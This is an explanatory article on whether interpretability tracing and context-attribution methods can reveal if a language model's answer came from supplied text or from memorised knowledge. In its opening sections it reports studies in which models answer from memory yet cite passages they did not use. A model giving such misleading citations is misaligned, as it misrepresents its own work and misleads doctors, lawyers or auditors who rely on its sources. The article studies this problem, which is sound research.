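# Whether interpretability tracing shows what evidence a language model's answer relies on

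## Answers read from the prompt and answers recalled from training

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and it can get a fact from two places. One is the prompt, which may hold a document, a note or a list of facts along with the user's question (the supplied text, or context). The other is the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, which store links between things such as countries and their capitals (memorised associations, or parametric knowledge). Often both places hold the same fact. If a prompt contains the line "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and then asks for the capital of Germany, a model answers "Berlin" whether it uses the line or ignores it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this case to show that a citation doesn't reveal which source the model used either.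 A model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree, producing the same output as a model that used the passage.

Whether the model read or recalled an answer like "Berlin" matters little, but the difference matters in medicine, law and auditing. When a doctor asks what dose a patient's chart prescribes, the model may give the usual adult dose from memory. That will match the chart for most patients, but not for one whose dose a colleague halved because of kidney disease, and the earlier correct answers will have given the doctor no warning. A lawyer runs the same risk with a contract whose notice period differs from the standard one. For an auditor, even a correct answer is a problem, because the auditor must show that a figure rests on the ledger, and a figure the model learned from press coverage during training is no evidence of what the ledger contains. Wallat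 and colleagues also single out legal and medical work, partly because the documents are so complex that checking an answer against them is hard.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often models answer from memory when the prompt gives a different value. The study planted false values in the passages given to six open models and asked the questions again. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims kept the original value, which could then only have come from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, at least 89% of those claims still carried a citation. All six models are small by current standards, but in the one family tested at several sizes, the share of claims that kept the original value rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest.

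### Inside a transformer

Establishing the source of an answer from the inside takes some knowledge of the machinery. The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Neither block overwrites the vector at a position. Each one takes the vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back, so every position carries a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

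r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is what attention added in that layer and m(i) is what the MLP added. The starting value r(0) is the token's own vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes stays available to all the later layers unless one of them cancels it.

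Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each attention block has many heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights (the attention pattern) over that position and the ones before it, and uses them to bring in a mixture of what the residual stream holds there. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head computes where to take information from separately from what to carry across.

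An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to get the activations of its neurons. There are typically about four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream, so a second matrix maps the activations back to the stream's size. To a first approximation, the block works like a lookup table, in that certain patterns in the stream activate certain neurons, and each active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the block's output.

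After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also approximately a sum, though a rescaling step near the end complicates this slightly. Part of the score for "Berlin" can therefore come from the note and part from memory, but the size of each part can't be determined from the final score alone. If either part would have been enough to produce the answer without the other, the answer is overdetermined.

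### Recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave an early account of recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They first ran each prompt normally and recorded all the internal vectors. They then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject's name, which tended to spoil the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one vector from the normal run at one layer and one position, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

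Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a name while the model processes the name's last token.

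In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the right fact gets from the name to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 and the somewhat larger GPT-J, mostly by switching off parts of the models. In their account, the early MLP layers add information associated with the name to the vector at its last token, whether or not it is relevant to the prompt. For "Iron Man", that vector translates into vocabulary items such as Marvel, Ultron, suit, armor and Stark. Next, information about the relation (what the prompt asks about the name) reaches the final position. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the attribute that fits, so that "Beats Music is owned by" leads to "Apple".

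Switching off the early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut the share of related words at the name's position by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. Blocking the final position from attending to the name, in the middle and upper layers, lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. The extraction step also selects the right attribute from many candidates. Just before it, that attribute ranked around 1,000th on average when tokens were ranked using the name's vector, and attention brought it to the top.

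These are old, small models, and the roles of attention and MLPs vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places factual associations more in attention than in MLPs for Qwen-based models. The account was incomplete even for GPT-2, where Geva and colleagues saw attention extract the attribute in 68.2% of cases and found heads that store links between names and attributes in their own weights. Recall also uses attention for its last step, so attention to the prompt does not show that the answer was read from it. A head that attends from the end of the prompt to a name may be fetching something the MLPs added there from memory, which the prompt never mentioned. The prompts in both studies left the answer out, so memory was the only possible source, and the experiments could not show what happens when a document in the prompt contains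 the same fact.

### Copying from the prompt

The best-understood mechanism for copying text from the prompt is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in toy models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Suppose a note mentions "Ms Varga", with "Varga" as a single token for simplicity, and "Ms" appears again some lines later. A head in an earlier layer copies the identity of the previous token, "Ms", into the position of "Varga". At the second "Ms", a head in a later layer matches the current token against that information, puts most of its attention on "Varga" and raises the logit of "Varga". This takes two layers because the two positions have no information in common at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

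*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on random sequences. When A is followed by B and A later appears again, the head makes B more likely, whatever A and B are. The main difference from recall is that the copied text need not have occurred in training, so an induction head can copy an invented surname as well as a famous one.

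Answering a question from a document usually requires looser matching than this. For example, "Who signed the report?" and "the report bears Ms Varga's signature" share few words in the same order. Olsson and colleagues argue that similar heads also match the current passage to earlier ones that only resemble it, and that such heads may account for most of a model's ability to use its context. When they removed heads from small models, that ability dropped, which is causal evidence. They acknowledge that their evidence for large models with MLPs is mainly correlational. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, later found heads that copy the meaning of whole words alongside the ones that copy token by token.

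### Neurons, features and dictionaries

Each layer or head does many unrelated jobs, so researchers need a smaller unit to say that a model represented "Germany" or "capital city" while producing its answer. Single neurons are smaller, but they are hard to interpret because they can be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An investigator learns very little from seeing that such a neuron is active.

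The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of neuron activity, that is, its own mixture of neurons. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere with one another a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used tiny networks to show when storing extra concepts is worth this interference. They gave a network five concepts to store in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important if the concepts were present most of the time. If each concept was usually absent, it stored more than two, in directions that weren't all at right angles, because concepts that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

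A feature, in the sense that matters for tracing, is a learned direction that tends to stand for a recognisable concept. Researchers find features by training a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, on recordings of the model's internal activity. It approximates each recorded vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the d's are fixed directions (the dictionary), each f is how strongly one feature is active, and b is a constant offset. Each f comes from a weighted sum of the entries of x, with negative results set to zero. Training penalises the squared error of the approximation and also the total size of the f's, so that only a few features are active at a time. This sparsity is what makes the problem solvable at all, since without it a great many different mixtures would fit the same vector equally well.

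Bricken and colleagues did this for a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded vectors, and focused on a run that produced 4,096 features. Legal language, DNA sequences and Hebrew text each had their own features. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in its summary of this work, *decomposing language models into understandable components*, that a blinded human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. A separate group, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), also had success with the technique in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. However, researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one splits the same activity more finely. Bricken and colleagues also take no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

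The case against neurons has also weakened. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to measure the output of the MLP block after its last matrix. When they used the neuron activations themselves, they needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the model's behaviour. With a better method of scoring each unit's importance, around 200 neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 accounted almost fully for its choice between singular and plural verbs, which is as sparse a result as autoencoder features give. However, the neurons in a small set that controls a behaviour may still be hard to label individually. The tracing method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features, which it takes from transcoders (trained substitutes for the MLP layers). It connects these features in an attribution graph of the steps that lead to an answer.

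### Observing a feature and intervening on it

A feature can be active without affecting the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features for "green" were active on the same token, in similar middle layers, and looked alike by the standard descriptions. The researchers then intervened, setting a feature to a value they chose and letting the rest of the computation run from there. Inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature seems to concern green as a numerical colour code. When the question was about the code for green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

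Similarly, an active feature does not by itself show which source an answer relies on. A feature for Berlin may well be active at the word "Berlin" in a note simply because the word is there, whether or not the answer depends on the note.

A graph only partly closes the gap, because it describes a substitute for the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as hypotheses to test by intervention. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When they inhibited the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California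 ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Neither Texas nor Austin appears in the prompt, so the intervention here confirmed a step of recall.

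## What it means for an answer to rely on supplied text, and how to test it from outside

A user's document, unlike the Dallas prompt, usually contains the answer, which the model may also have learned in training. Finding out which source the model used requires a testable definition of "used."

### Defining reliance

An answer relies on supplied text if reading that text helped to produce the answer on that particular run. This is a claim about what happened inside the model. Someone who can only change the prompt and look at the answers can't observe it, but they can test three simpler properties:

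- The text is necessary if the model would have answered differently without it.
- The text is sufficient if it would have produced the answer with no help from memory.
- The answer depends counterfactually on the text if a different fact in the text would have led to a matching change in the answer.

The last term comes from philosophy. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses David Lewis's 1973 definition, under which an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause but not without it. Strictly, that covers both deleting and rewriting a text, but the two tests can give different results, so it helps to treat them separately. Lewis also noted that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. An answer can therefore rely on a text without depending on it.

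Whether a text supports an answer is a separate question from whether the model relied on it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which means finding sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which means finding sources that caused the model to produce it. If a model misreads a contract and gives the wrong notice period, the contract caused the answer without supporting it. In the Berlin example, a line that the model ignored would support the answer without having caused it. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

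### A note about a sport

Suppose a prompt contains a one-line note, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of basketball", and then asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. The note and the model's memory agree. A second version replaces basketball with tennis in the note, so the note and the memory conflict. In a third, the note reads "Daven Korrish plays the sport of tennis". The name is invented, so the model has no memory of him, though an unfamiliar name can also change how the model processes the question.

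An investigator can delete the note, or edit it so that the sport is golf. The expected answers are:

| Note | Memory | Answer with the note | Note deleted | Sport edited to golf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan, basketball | basketball | basketball | basketball | golf if the note wins, basketball if memory wins |
| Michael Jordan, tennis | basketball | tennis if the note wins, basketball if memory wins | basketball | golf if the note wins, basketball if memory wins |
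| Daven Korrish, tennis | nothing | tennis | no answer, or a guess | golf |

The invented name gives the clearest result. The model has learned nothing about that name, so if it answers "tennis" the note was sufficient, and deleting or editing the note changes the answer. When the note pairs Michael Jordan with tennis, an answer of "tennis" almost certainly came from the note, and deleting the note confirms it. The tests reveal least in the first version, where the note agrees with what the model has already learned. That version matters most in practice, because most documents about well-known things also agree with what the model has learned.

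### Why deletion fails when the sources agree

Deleting the basketball note leaves the answer unchanged. That would happen if the model had ignored the note, but also if it had taken the answer from the note, because it produces "basketball" from memory once the note is gone. Mueller explains the problem with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and it shatters. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so a deletion test identifies neither rock as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes the standard usage of "overdetermination", in which causes contribute to an effect without being necessary for it.

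In a variant of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Philosophers call this preemption. Suzy's rock clearly broke the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown it, Billy's would have. Likewise, a model might get the sport from the note with memory as a backup, or from memory with the note as a backup. Mueller cites research that found such backups among the components of language models, but as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination inside a large language model.

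Measuring probabilities instead of answers helps a little. Deleting the note might lower the probability of "basketball" from 99% to 95%. Mueller expects causes in neural networks to often add up like this, so that each has some measurable effect. But the size of the drop depends on how well the model can answer from memory. If it is already sure of Michael Jordan's sport without the note, the drop will be small whichever source it used.

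Abbas and colleagues tested whether the drop in a claim's likelihood when a passage is removed can distinguish claims read from the passages from those recalled from memory. They used claims that they had already labelled by editing the passages. Given one claim of each kind, the measure correctly identified which was which between 54% and 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Their explanation is that removing a passage takes away support for every candidate value at once, so it never forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

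Asking the question without the note shows what the model can answer from memory, which is also different from what it uses when the note is there. One model that Abbas and colleagues tested could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of these it followed the edited passage when given one. The presence of text can also suppress recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study of six models that did not use the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases once the prompt contained other text, even irrelevant text. If the model answers "basketball" without the note, that is therefore weak evidence of what memory contributed when the note was there.

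### Editing the text

An edit forces the model to choose between the note and its memory. If the model answers "golf" after the note is changed to golf, the note can override memory. But the note and memory agreed before the edit, and the model may handle agreement and conflict differently. It might recall the sport, compare it with the note, and use the note's answer only when the two differ. Such a model would answer "golf" after the edit even though its earlier "basketball" came from memory.

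An answer that stays the same after the edit is ambiguous too. According to Wallat and colleagues, a model that used a passage may fall back on memory when that passage is changed. An answer of "basketball" after the edit therefore doesn't prove that the model had ignored the original note. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which would count a claim as recalled if the model had used the passage but gave the same answer after the passage was edited.

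Their results contain some evidence that conflict with memory changes a model's behaviour. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, gave the edited value but added the value it remembered and stated that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. Models also returned to the remembered value more often when the edit was less plausible. When the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, a 7-billion-parameter model kept the original in 4.6% of cases. This rose to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A single rate therefore depends partly on how believable the edits were.

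Edits can also be incomplete. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the body of each passage but not its title, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but they counted the answer as recalled from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured recall rates.

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, built their edited pairs more strictly. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They replaced the correct answer throughout the supporting paragraphs with a false one of the same type, such as another birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. They kept a pair only if a separate model could recover the intended answer from each version, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from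 MuSiQue.

They used the pairs to study conflicts between the supplied text and the model's own written reasoning, rather than its memory. Each model reasoned from one version of the evidence, then answered with the other version in the prompt. In one set-up, it continued directly from its reasoning. In the other, a new request contained the reasoning followed by the current evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 24.0% of HotpotQA conflicts in the first set-up and 78.0% in the second. Yet when the two versions agreed, deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both set-ups, so a deletion test would not have distinguished them. This is direct evidence that how much a source helps is separate from whether the model follows it in a conflict, and there's no obvious reason why memory should be an exception.

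Order also mattered. For two of the three models that Li and colleagues compared this way, placing the evidence before the reasoning instead of after it closed 60% to 91% of the gap between the set-ups. Someone who edits the Michael Jordan note should therefore keep everything else in the prompt where it was, because otherwise the change in layout may affect the result.

Editing the supplied text can still reveal changes that accuracy on the original text does not show. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by having it write its own answers while a larger model corrected it at each step. They then asked it questions about scientific papers, both in their original form and with one crucial fact changed. Training raised its accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered its accuracy on the edited ones from 44.5%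 to 39.2%. When the model had answered correctly from the original paper, it kept that answer after the edit 35.8% of the time, up from 20.1% before training.

Xu and colleagues also prepared control versions of each paper. Accuracy rose about as much on paraphrased papers as on the originals, so the model hadn't just become sensitive to any change in wording. When they deleted the evidence, the model correctly declined to answer 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0% before training. Training increased the share of old answers by about 5 percentage points where the untrained model preferred the original answer least, and by about 20 where it preferred it most. Memory probably explains this pattern, though the researchers don't treat the pattern as proof of an internal mechanism.

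None of these tests can show whether an answer relied on the supplied text or the model's memory when the two agree. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It labelled 87.1% of such answers as coming from the supplied text, but neither deleting nor editing that text can confirm the labels.

### Masking cited passages

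When a model cites its evidence, an investigator can remove the cited passages and check whether the answer changes. This test needs a control, because removing anything from a prompt may change the answer. Xiang, Guan and colleagues (2026) included one in *DocTrace*. Their system answers questions about long documents and outputs a graph linking its answer to particular paragraphs, tables and charts. Because the graph is part of the system's output, it is closer to a detailed set of citations than to a graph of internal features.

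The researchers took questions that the system had answered correctly, masked the blocks it had cited and asked again. The answer changed in 264 of 319 cases (82.8%). When they instead masked the same number of blocks that it had not cited, the answer changed in 30 of 313 cases (9.6%). The gap is good evidence that the cited blocks were usually necessary.

In the other 55 cases, the model still gave the answer without the cited evidence. It may have remembered the answer, found the same information in another passage, or guessed correctly, and masking can't distinguish between these. The overall figure is probably high partly because the questions concern the contents of specific documents, which the model is unlikely to have memorised. The same test on the basketball note should show no change. Xiang and colleagues describe their result as showing that the answers depend on the cited evidence,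 but not that the model internally follows its graph.

### Scoring every part of the context

Other methods do without the model's citations and score each part of the context for its effect on the answer. The best known is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, designed for contributive attribution. It splits the context into sentences, removes random subsets of them and records how probable the original answer remains each time. It then fits the formula

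log(f / (1 − f)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

where f is the probability of the original answer, each v is 1 if a sentence stays in and 0 if it is removed, and b is a constant. Each weight w becomes the score of its sentence. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

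Cohen-Wang and colleagues test such scores with further deletions. They measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls when they remove the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores rank random sets of sentences by the effect of removing them. The method does well on both measures. When an attacker had hidden instructions in the context, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

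ContextCite is designed to credit no part of the context when the model answers from what it learned in training. But a low score for the basketball note could mean either that the model recalled the answer from training or that it used the note but could have given the same answer without it. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on one of their models, it ranked claims by source no better than guessing (51%).

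### The Aalto study

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this problem in ContextCite and three similar methods. Their motivating example is a documentation passage which correctly explains that a function works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model's weights already contain this fact, removing the passage changes the response little, so the passage gets a low score even though a user would need it to check the answer. The researchers distinguish two meanings of "contribute". A passage's text may change the response, or the knowledge in the passage may contribute to the response, wherever the model got that knowledge. They think a good method should give a supporting passage a high score even if the same knowledge is in the model's weights, and should also be able to tell whether the model drew on the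 passage or its weights.

To control what the models knew, the researchers fine-tuned each one (trained it further) on one of two collections of cybersecurity text and held the other back. For each multiple-choice question about cybersecurity, they retrieved three relevant passages from each collection, shuffled the six, and had GPT-4o join them into one document. This gave 1,987 questions. With no document in the prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the models had learned relevant material. The researchers also tested the larger Qwen3-32B.

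The other three methods differ mainly in what they compute. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time. TracLLM repeatedly halves the context and keeps searching the most influential parts. It scores each part by its effect on the answer, both on its own and when removed. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for the context.

Trinh and colleagues first measured whether each method picked useful passages, using the models before fine-tuning. They compared accuracy (Acc) with the full context, with no context, with only the top-scoring passages and with those passages removed:

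Sufficiency = (Acc with only the top passages − Acc with no context) / (Acc with full context − Acc with no context)

Necessity = (Acc with full context − Acc without the top passages) / (Acc with full context − Acc with no context)

Suppose a model gets 40% right with no context and 80% with all six passages. If the top passage alone brings it to 70%, sufficiency is 30/40, or 0.75. If the model still gets 75% without that passage, necessity is 5/40, or about 0.13. The researchers combine the two into a quality score, the square root of their product.

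For ranking agreement, they compared how a method ordered the passages before and after fine-tuning, with most of the weight on the top positions. The value is 1 if the order stays the same. For Qwen3-32B, with one top passage per question, the results were:

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Quality | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
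| AttriBoT | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Sufficiency scores are far higher than necessity scores for all four methods. The top passage often helps a great deal alone, but removing it makes little difference when the other five remain. The passages evidently overlap, so many answers have more than one sufficient source in the context, even before fine-tuning adds anything to the model's memory. TracLLM had the best quality score in seven of the nine combinations of model and number of top passages, but its rankings were among the least stable.

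Ranking agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 across all models and methods. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33 on this measure, so the lowest values are barely above chance. Scores from the three methods based on the answer's probability also fell after fine-tuning, as expected if memory had made the passages less necessary. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. However, fine-tuning does more than add facts, so determining how much of the change in rankings is due to memory would require a comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text.

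For source separation, the researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning but not before. They then used each method's scores to label every passage as "in the weights" or "only in the context", and calculated

Source separation = passages with the correct label / all passages

Half the passages came from each collection, so random labels would score 0.5. All four methods scored close to that, and the best score was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B.

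This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels record which collection a passage came from, not how the model reached its answer. A model can use a supplied passage that it also saw in fine-tuning, or answer from memory when given a new passage. In either case, a method that correctly identified the source of the answer would predict the wrong label. The held-back passages may also have appeared in the models' original training data, which isn't public.

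Every question the researchers kept was one the fine-tuned model could answer from memory, so deleting a passage should have had little effect whichever collection it came from. The labelling rules mostly compare the scores for a question with one another, so they will sort even six tiny positive scores into two groups. A result near chance is therefore expected from this design. It confirms that scores based on removing text carry little information when the model can answer from memory, but it doesn't measure how often the methods misjudge where an answer came from.

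### Is the Aalto standard fair?

The demand for stable scores seems unfair if it is meant to show that the methods fail at their own task. ContextCite estimates how removing part of the text changes an answer. If the model learns the fact and removal then matters less, the score should fall. In the Aalto researchers' own tests on LLaMA3-8B, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of random deletions very well, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 on three standard datasets. A score that stayed high whatever the model remembered would be closer to a measure of whether the text supports the answer.

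The complaint applies more strongly to how people use the scores. A reviewer who takes a low score to mean a passage is irrelevant will discard the passage that an auditor needs. *SelfCite* (2025) goes further and uses the effect of removing cited sentences as a reward in training. A good citation could then receive almost no reward if it supports a fact the model can state without the source. Trinh and colleagues identify this as a case in which the scores could mislead.

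Their two requirements also conflict for any single score, because a score that stays the same when the model learns a fact can't show that the model now has a second source for it. To meet both, a method would need to report the contributions of the text and of memory separately, which is roughly what the researchers recommend for future work.

Even on the narrower, text-level reading, the removal methods can miss reliance on the passage. Suppose the fine-tuned model still takes its answer from the passage but could also produce it from what it learned in fine-tuning. Removing the passage doesn't change the answer, so the score is near zero even though the answer came from the text. The score is also near zero if the model has switched to answering from memory, and in that case it is correct. Telling these two cases apart requires a record of the steps the model took while the passage was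 still in the prompt.

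## Drawing the graph of features that lead to an answer

An attribution graph is an attempt to trace a model's answer to one prompt back through the features that contributed to it, to the prompt's tokens. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To build a graph, they train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, fit it to a single run of the model, calculate how much each part of that run contributed to later parts, and remove the parts that made little difference.

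### Training the substitute

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features that are active at one place in the model, but it doesn't show how they arose from earlier features. MLP blocks lie between the two sets of features, and a block's response to one input depends on all its other inputs. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the block's output from its input, using only a few active features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

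Each of those transcoders replaced one MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all the later ones. An encoder computes how active the features of layer ℓ are from the residual stream x(ℓ):

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) belongs to one feature and holds the direction in the stream to which that feature responds. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are. A decoder then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all the earlier ones:

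ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

A per-layer transcoder has only the last of these terms. Training adjusts all the matrices to minimise

Loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d(i)‖ · a(i))

The loss sums the squared differences between the predictions and the real MLP outputs y(ℓ) over all the layers, then adds tanh terms that penalise activity, summed over all the features. The vector d(i) joins together everything that feature i writes to any layer, and the researchers choose the constants λ and c. Because tanh rises from zero and then levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features instead of measuring their total activity.

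The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. On average, a token activated 88 features in the first and 235 in the second. Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time, but the same one then works for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that on a single H100, a data-centre chip, training would take about 210 hours for a transcoder with 2 million features on Google's open Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

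### Fitting it to one prompt

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which often disagrees with the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the trivial ones. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two models' top choices matched about 50% of the time. They disagree partly because small errors compound, since each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

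Someone who wants to know why the original model answered "tennis" can't use a substitute that might have answered something else. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns and its normalisation factors, which rescale the vector at each position before a block uses it. They then hold both fixed at the recorded values. At every layer and position they also add the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed:

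error(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

With these corrections, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and the final scores exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the replacement model works the way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. Only interventions can show how closely the two models still agree once something changes.

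Freezing attention and normalisation, and replacing the MLPs with the transcoder, makes the input to each feature a simple weighted sum of earlier activity. But because attention is frozen, the graph shows what an attention head moved from one position to another, not why it attended there. This is a serious gap when the question is whether the model looked something up in a note.

### Nodes and edges

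The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely answer tokens. Each feature node represents one feature at one position. If a feature for tennis is active both inside a note and at the end of the question, the graph has two nodes for it, so an investigator can see where in the prompt the model represented the sport. An error node contains whatever the transcoder failed to predict. It has outputs but no inputs, because the method cannot trace the error further back.

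An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target. A source with an activation of 3 and a w of 0.5 therefore contributes 1.5. The value of w combines all the routes from source to target that don't pass through another feature. Some stay at one position in the residual stream. Others pass through one or more attention heads, each scaled by its frozen attention weight. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so together they account for all of its input, even if some of that input comes from error nodes.

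*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open implementation of the method. It runs one backward pass for each target, which gives the exact effect of every earlier node on that target. A backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find how earlier numbers affect a later one. Some older methods instead switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model each time.

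Long documents are still a problem, because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt and even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by starting at the answer and tracing back only from the nodes that seem most influential. They count a node as an error until they trace it.

### How much of the answer each source carries

A note usually affects the answer through several steps, so its contribution depends on whole paths. Ameisen and colleagues calculate this by replacing the edge weights with their absolute values and rescaling them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. The results form a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the combined strength of all two-step paths, multiplying again gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node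 on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a limited number of terms because paths run only from earlier layers to later ones.

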